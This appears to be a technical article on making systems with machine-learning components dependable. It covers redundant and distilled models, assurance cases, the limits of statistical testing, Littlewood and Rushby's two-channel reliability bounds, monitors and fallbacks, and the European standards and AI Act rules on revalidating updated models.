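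Checking predictions with a small, less precise second accelerator takes even fewer resources. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) suggests using one to catch large deviations in the main accelerator's predictions while accepting small ones.

None of these methods helps against errors in the network itself, which identical copies share.

### Shared layers and distilled ensembles

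Several models that process the same image often repeat similar work in their early layers. They can share those layers and keep only their final parts, called heads, separate. In *Visual Perception Engine*, Łucki, Becktor and colleagues (2025) combined heads for estimating distance, detecting objects and labelling image regions with shared layers. The combined network had 69% fewer parameters than three separate models. In a test with eight heads, sharing made processing up to 2.3 times faster.

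The software that connected the heads offset some of the savings. It runs each head as a separate process, so that a crash in one does not stop the others. Each added head used 214 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 96 megabytes for a complete separate model. With four heads, the software used more than four processor cores, while the separate models used less than one. A simpler program that ran the heads one after another was just as fast when the heads were well optimised, and needed only 48 megabytes per head.

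Output heads that share layers do not fail independently. If glare makes the early layers lose the information about a pedestrian, no head can recover it, so agreement between the heads is weak evidence that they are right. Shared layers suit a system that needs several kinds of output better than one that needs an independent check.

Distillation replaces an ensemble with one model, the student, trained to copy the ensemble's outputs. The student takes about as much computation to run as any single model of its size, but it may lose the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful as a monitor. If one member gives a 95% probability of a car and another gives 5%, their average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%. A student trained on the averages cannot learn to distinguish these cases. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) reports that this simple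 form of distillation performs poorly for that reason, and recommends distilling into a smaller ensemble instead.

*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) describes a student model, trained from an ensemble, that predicts a range of probabilities for each class. In the paper's tests, the student detected unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than several existing methods, and it needed much less computation to run than an ensemble.

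*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) had less success over a year of network data, as its students did not keep the ensemble's ability to detect unknown services. The ensemble's members rarely disagreed, so the students had little disagreement to copy. The researchers also planted a misleading clue, and the small students relied on it about twice as much as a much larger model did. A team that distils an ensemble should retest the students on unfamiliar inputs, since ordinary accuracy may not reveal the loss.

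### Sensors, data and people

Besides buying a second sensor, someone has to mount it, align it with the first, keep it clean and check the alignment after every repair. The sensor also produces a second stream of images to label.

Each specialist model learns from only part of the training data. Suppose a car-park operator labels 1,000 new images a month and 5% of them show foggy nights. A specialist trained only on foggy nights would get 50 new images a month, so collecting 10,000 would take almost 17 years. A generalist can learn from all 1,000 each month. The operator could pay for extra recordings on foggy nights. It could also add artificial fog to other images, but would then have to show that the fog is realistic enough.

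Maintenance work grows with the number of models. If each model has two problems a year and each takes an engineer four days to fix, one model requires eight days of work a year and five require 40. The four days are an assumption, though repairs of that length were common in the survey by Naveed and colleagues.

Each added component multiplies the number of version combinations that a system can run. Suppose a system has a detector, a router and a monitor, and four versions of each are in use because some sites update late. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, and a fourth component with four versions would raise the number to 256. At two hours per test, testing all 64 takes 128 hours. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of versions from different components, but they can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions run together. Releasing all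 components as one numbered set reduces the 64 combinations to four, but an urgent fix to one component then requires a new release of the whole set.

Components also have to agree on what their data means. If a new detector gives box positions as fractions of the image width and the old one gave them in pixels, the voter may still run but match none of the boxes. A monitor that accepts confidence scores above 0.9 may need a new threshold after the model is retrained, even if the data format stays the same. Kolawole and colleagues note that some trained routers need retraining for every new task or model.

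A fault in the code that combines the models' outputs can cancel the benefit of the extra models. In the earlier voting example, three models reduced the error rate from 5% to 3.6%. If the combining code then corrupts about 1.5% of the correct results, for instance by pairing images from different moments, the system is no more accurate than one model. Even in the satellite chip, most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voting and error-correction circuits.

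### When one model is the better purchase

Suppose the car park produces one count a minute, or 525,600 a year. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 3.6% avoids about 7,400 wrong counts. If each costs the operator one cent in lost business, the two extra models save $74 a year, less than the cost of a few hours of an engineer's time. Retraining one model regularly and showing "count unavailable" when a check fails is the better choice.

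The same choice makes sense for most systems that have a harmless default and whose errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. The case for it is even stronger if correct answers arrive quickly enough for retraining, or if tests show that the second model mostly fails on the same inputs. Training on the system's own conditions should come first, since it helped far more than routing did in Reda and colleagues' tests of road-image detectors.

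If the main worry is a failed server, the fallback can be a smaller model on another machine. In *MEL*, Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues (2025) trained small backup models that work together when all servers are running and separately when one fails. Together, the models performed similarly to the original at 40% of its size. After a failure, the system kept 95.6% of their combined accuracy, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to about 76%. But each model is trained to handle every kind of input, so they may still make the same errors in fog.

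A second complete channel is easier to justify when a wrong output can injure someone within seconds and stopping is also dangerous. A self-driving car on a motorway cannot safely withhold its output, as a counting system can by reporting "count unavailable". Maintaining the car's main channel better does not give it another way to reach the hard shoulder if that channel fails.

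## Showing that the combined system is safe enough

After adding a second channel, someone must still show that the two channels together are safe enough, by setting out the evidence and explaining why it supports that claim. Engineers call the result an assurance case, or a safety case if it concerns only safety. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around one. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, explains that each safety claim in such a case needs supporting evidence and logical reasoning.

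For a system with several parts, the case has to support three claims:

- Each part does its job throughout the operating domain.
- The parts rarely fail together.
- The component that joins them, such as a voter or an arbiter, chooses correctly and rarely fails.

Suppose a main channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the backup cannot cope with 1% of those failures, and the arbiter fails dangerously once in 10 million hours. The system then fails at a rate of about

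10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The team has to measure the 1% in situations where the main channel failed. If it tested the backup in ordinary driving instead and saw 1 failure in 10,000 situations, it would calculate 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the combined system, which is ten times too low. Even with a perfect backup, the arbiter's 10⁻⁷ would remain.

### Why testing is not enough

If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, it survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−pt). This probability falls to 5% when pt is about 3. A team therefore needs about 3/p hours of testing without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

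| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 340 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last requirement to about 470 million hours.

Aviation's targets are stricter. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If ten systems each have ten ways to cause a catastrophe, and none of these 100 events should happen in the life of the fleet, each may occur at most about once in a billion hours. Testing would take 3 billion hours to support that rate, which is 300 times the life of the fleet.

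Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the rougher rule that a system which has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n. The rule assumes that all failure rates were equally plausible before the test, which makes the chance of m further hours without failure n/(n + m). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 10 million more is about 1 in 10,000. An assessor with other reasons to trust the system can justify better odds, and most of an assurance case consists of such reasons.

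Drift weakens even the evidence a team has already collected. Suppose a fleet of test cars completes 300 million hours without a failure, and 1% of those hours are foggy. This supports a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour for that mix of weather. But the fleet spent only 3 million hours in fog, which supports a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per foggy hour. If the cars then move to a coast where 10% of hours are foggy, they could fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour without contradicting the test results.

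Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to use random testing to support claims of failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand (an occasion on which the system has to act). They require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that testers can reliably tell whether each response was right. Drift after testing breaks the first condition. The second is hard to meet in perception, where the "right" answers are often labels made by people who saw the same blurred image as the system.

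The National Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and measuring errors in each, so that good results in common conditions cannot hide bad ones in rare conditions. They also recommend that a separate team specify and collect the test data. Both measures help, but someone must still guess what the scenarios are. A team can test a novelty detector only on novelties it has thought of, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether these represent the ones the system will meet. The detector that decides whether the system is inside its operating domain has the same weakness, and it may also be a learned model that makes errors.

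### Splitting a strict requirement

Since nobody can test a learned channel to 10⁻⁸, designers try to place most of the burden on something easier to analyse. ISO 26262 allows this through decomposition. A requirement at level D, the strictest, can become one of three pairs:

- two requirements at level B;
- one at level C and one at level A;
- one at level D and one that needs only ordinary quality management.

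The last pair is attractive for a learned main channel because a simple checker takes on level D, and the model needs no special integrity level for that requirement. Littlewood and Rushby cite similar guidelines in aviation, under which a system at Level A, the highest level, can consist of a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this thinking to a vehicle with a learned sensor and guards that detect when the vehicle is about to leave its permitted conditions. It recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, because they need more assurance than the sensor does, and learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify. The safety case must then also claim that the guards detect the problem and that the recovery action returns the vehicle to its permitted conditions in time.

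Decomposition is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and for cascades, in which one element's failure disables the other. With a learned element, they also have to check for shared training data, shared labels and weather in which both sensors fail. Each element must also meet the original requirement on its own, which is why BMW could not lower the level of its individual sensor channels.

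The levels concern design faults, so it would be a mistake for designers to multiply them as if they were probabilities. A split does not loosen the numerical targets for random hardware failures. It also does not deal with functional insufficiencies, so the safety case needs separate evidence about joint errors.

### A channel that may be perfect

Joint errors are difficult to estimate because some inputs are hard for every channel. Littlewood and Rushby avoided this difficulty for one kind of system. Their work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its probability of failure had to be at most 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no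 design faults.

Channel A is the complex one and channel B is the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it would never fail in a critical way, however long it ran. Their argument has four steps.

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
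4. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole channel and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about it, so they can be multiplied.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails with probability at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

A hard input may make A fail, but it cannot change whether B is perfect. The usual objection to multiplication, that a hard input tends to make both channels fail, therefore does not apply here.

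If drift such as fog raises A's failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹, the bound rises to 10⁻³. The team does not have to remeasure how often both channels fail together, because a perfect B is perfect for every mix of inputs, provided that its specification still describes the world correctly.

Adding a second learned model does not improve this bound. A detector that has made even one critical error in testing is certainly imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound equals A's failure probability. The second model may still help, but the team would have to show that by measuring how often both models are wrong on the same input.

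### What the multiplication leaves out

In practice, assessors do not know either probability, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers understood the task well or badly. If the developers understood it well, A fails with probability 0.0001 and B is imperfect with probability 0.001. If they understood it badly, the probabilities are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice the 10⁻⁵ obtained by multiplying the averages.

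Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for everything that could undermine both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared mechanism. They assume that the system certainly fails in that case. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

With C = 10⁻⁵, the example gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels soon stops helping, because the total cannot fall below C. Even if both probabilities were 10⁻⁴, with a product of 10⁻⁸, the total would be slightly above 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby chose this C partly because 10⁻⁵ is the recommended limit for claims about common causes in British nuclear practice. C could be far larger for two channels that monitor the same road in the same fog.

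Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids estimating C by working with degrees of confidence. If assessors are 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, because the 5% and 10% doubts add up to at most 15%, however they are related. But a 15% doubt is large for a system that could kill people, and the method does not limit how high the failure probability could be if the doubt is justified.

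It is also hard to estimate the probability that a channel is perfect. A 1% chance of imperfection means roughly that 1 in 100 channels developed in the same way would contain a critical fault, but nobody has built 100 such channels to check. Littlewood and Rushby cite values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible for carefully verified software, but admit that there is no experience in assessing such probabilities. Good evidence would include a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the software meets it, and tests without a single failure. If this final assessment found a fault, the claim of probable perfection would no longer hold, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel instead of patching it.

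A more practical objection is that the channel may check against the wrong limit. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The roll rates were real, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a limit that did not hold in extreme conditions. A range check on a learned model's inputs can fail in the same way.

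The logic that combines the channels can also block a correct alarm from a monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent computer could detect the low level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, but this rule made the alarm depend on the equipment it was supposed to check.

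For a monitor that watches a continuously running main channel, Littlewood and Rushby replace the probability per demand with a rate. The system's dangerous failure rate is at most

M + F × P(monitor is imperfect),

where F is the main channel's failure rate and M the rate of failures caused by anything the two share. If F is 10⁻⁴ per hour and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the second term is 10⁻⁷. But if a shared sensor causes dangerous failures at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. A better proof of the monitor's software would then achieve almost nothing, while a separate sensor could reduce the rate by up to ten times.

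False alarms need a separate calculation, and their seriousness depends on how the system responds to an alarm. A false fuel warning makes the pilots do some unnecessary checks, but blanking the instruments because of a false alarm during a stall could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

### Layers of defence and learned checkers

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby propose applying this way of thinking to learned systems in general. They argue for "safe use of AI", which means building a system that stays safe when the model is wrong, over "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy. Engineers can assure conventional software because they know how it works, but they do not know how a large learned model works. They should therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. The system should have several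 separate layers of defence with different designs, so that no single failure causes an accident.

The argument is strongest where conventional software can check the output. A program can confirm that a delivery schedule assigns no driver to two places at once, even if only a learned model can find a good schedule. Perception is harder to check, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the guard on a perception system may itself need machine learning. They require such a guard to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable.

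That last condition may be impossible to meet by testing. Suppose a main channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The learned checker may then miss only one in 10,000 of the main channel's failures. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs the checker to catch about 30,000 such failures without missing any. Collecting that many failures takes about 300 million hours, as long as testing the complete system.

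The team can shorten this by provoking failures in a simulator or on a test track, or by collecting them from many vehicles with human drivers on board. It can also test the checker on ordinary inputs, of which 30,000 are easy to find. Each shortcut adds an assumption. Provoked failures must resemble natural ones. Results on ordinary inputs are relevant only if the checker does no worse on inputs the main model gets wrong, and redundant models usually have done worse on those.

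A learned checker can still be worth having. If it catches 90% of the main channel's dangerous failures, it reduces their rate tenfold, and catching about 29 such failures without a miss is enough to support that figure. But it cannot easily support a claim of 10⁻⁸. For that, at least one layer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a proof about a simple obstacle check or a physical limit on speed. Where no such layer is possible, the safer course is to narrow the operating domain until the team can support the remaining claims.

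### What standards and European law require

Certification rules for conventional software assume that engineers wrote down what each part should do. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from the aircraft, rail and car industries, points out that data, rather than programmed instructions, determines how a learned component behaves. Its analysis covers only models whose training ends before the system enters service, which excludes methods that keep adjusting themselves in operation.

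Several documents try to fill the gap.

| Document | Covers | On redundancy, monitoring or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Treats architectural measures and safety during operation as part of the case |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), with TS 22440 as its follow-up | AI and functional safety in all industries | Includes conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI |
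| ASTM F3269 (2017, revised 2021) | Aircraft with complex functions | Describes a monitor that switches from an untrusted function to a recovery function |
| UL 4600 (third edition 2023) | Autonomous products | Asks for a safety case and leaves the choice of architecture to the developer |
| EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) | Learned components in European aviation | Asks for a monitor that checks whether inputs stay within the operating domain |
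| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of learned components for aviation | A joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, centred on the development process |

ASTM F3269 is closest to the Simplex architecture. The others mostly require developers to justify whatever arrangement they choose, so following them does not by itself show that two models fail on different inputs.

According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but they are free to use other means. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life, which makes unmanaged drift a legal problem as well as a technical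 one. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement is directly relevant to a lender whose system learns only from the applicants it approves.

The act's introductory recitals, which explain its purpose, come closer to describing a monitor with a fallback. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* reproduces the passage on fail-safe plans, which let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries.

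These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. The new dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the act and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Annex III includes credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, so the lender has until December 2027.

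Self-driving cars and aircraft are largely outside Article 15, because the act leaves them to the EU's vehicle and aviation rules. The amendment moved machinery into the same group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### What to show again when a model changes

Every retrained model is a new component, so the hours driven with its predecessor do not count as a test of it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the lifecycle into data management, training, verification and deployment, and sends a model that fails verification back to the earlier stages. In a system with several parts, a change to one can also invalidate evidence about the others.

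| Part replaced | What the team must show again | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Errors in each condition; joint errors with other models; the monitor's misses and false alarms; response time | Proof of a safety channel that does not rely on the model |
| Monitor | Misses, false alarms and delay; how often the fallback runs | The main model's own error rates |
| Safety channel | Its proof; the states from which it can recover; the switching threshold | The main model's own error rates |
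| Voter or arbiter | Behaviour for every combination of agreeing, disagreeing and silent channels | Each channel's own results |
| Shared sensor | Nearly everything that uses its data | Proofs that do not depend on the sensor's properties |

Retraining a network can make both the routing table and the monitor out of date. A monitor that compares the network's internal values with stored ones needs new reference values, because the retrained network may represent the same runway differently.

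An update can improve one model and still make the combined system worse. Suppose the old model was wrong on 5% of inputs and the second model shared 30% of those errors, so both were wrong on 1.5%. The new model is wrong on only 4%, but the update introduced some new errors, many of them on inputs that the second model also gets wrong. The second model now shares half of the new model's errors, so both are wrong on 2%. The update would have passed a release test that measured only the new model's error rate.

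With a verified safety channel, updates need much less testing before approval. In the example from Littlewood and Rushby's result, the learned channel needs a failure probability of only 10⁻³ per demand, and about 3,000 representative demands without a failure can support that figure. Testing the whole system directly to 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 such demands after every retrain. This advantage disappears if the new model shares more with the safety channel than the old one did, for example because it now uses the same lidar.

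Frequent updates also create more chances to pass a safety test by luck. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If a team submits 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test set makes this worse, because developers gradually adapt their models to it. The team should therefore record every attempt, including failures, and keep some test data that the developers never see.

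The National Academies expect systems in open environments to go through this cycle continually. When the system encounters a new kind of vehicle, its developers have to collect examples for training and verification, retrain the perception model and adjust the planner. Until they finish, the system depends on its monitor and fallback, so these must cope with the new vehicle before the main model is trained to recognise it.

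Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and covered in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A system that shifts weight among a fixed set of approved models might fit this exception if the provider set limits on the weights and tested it at those limits. Adding a newly trained model would be much harder to describe in advance.
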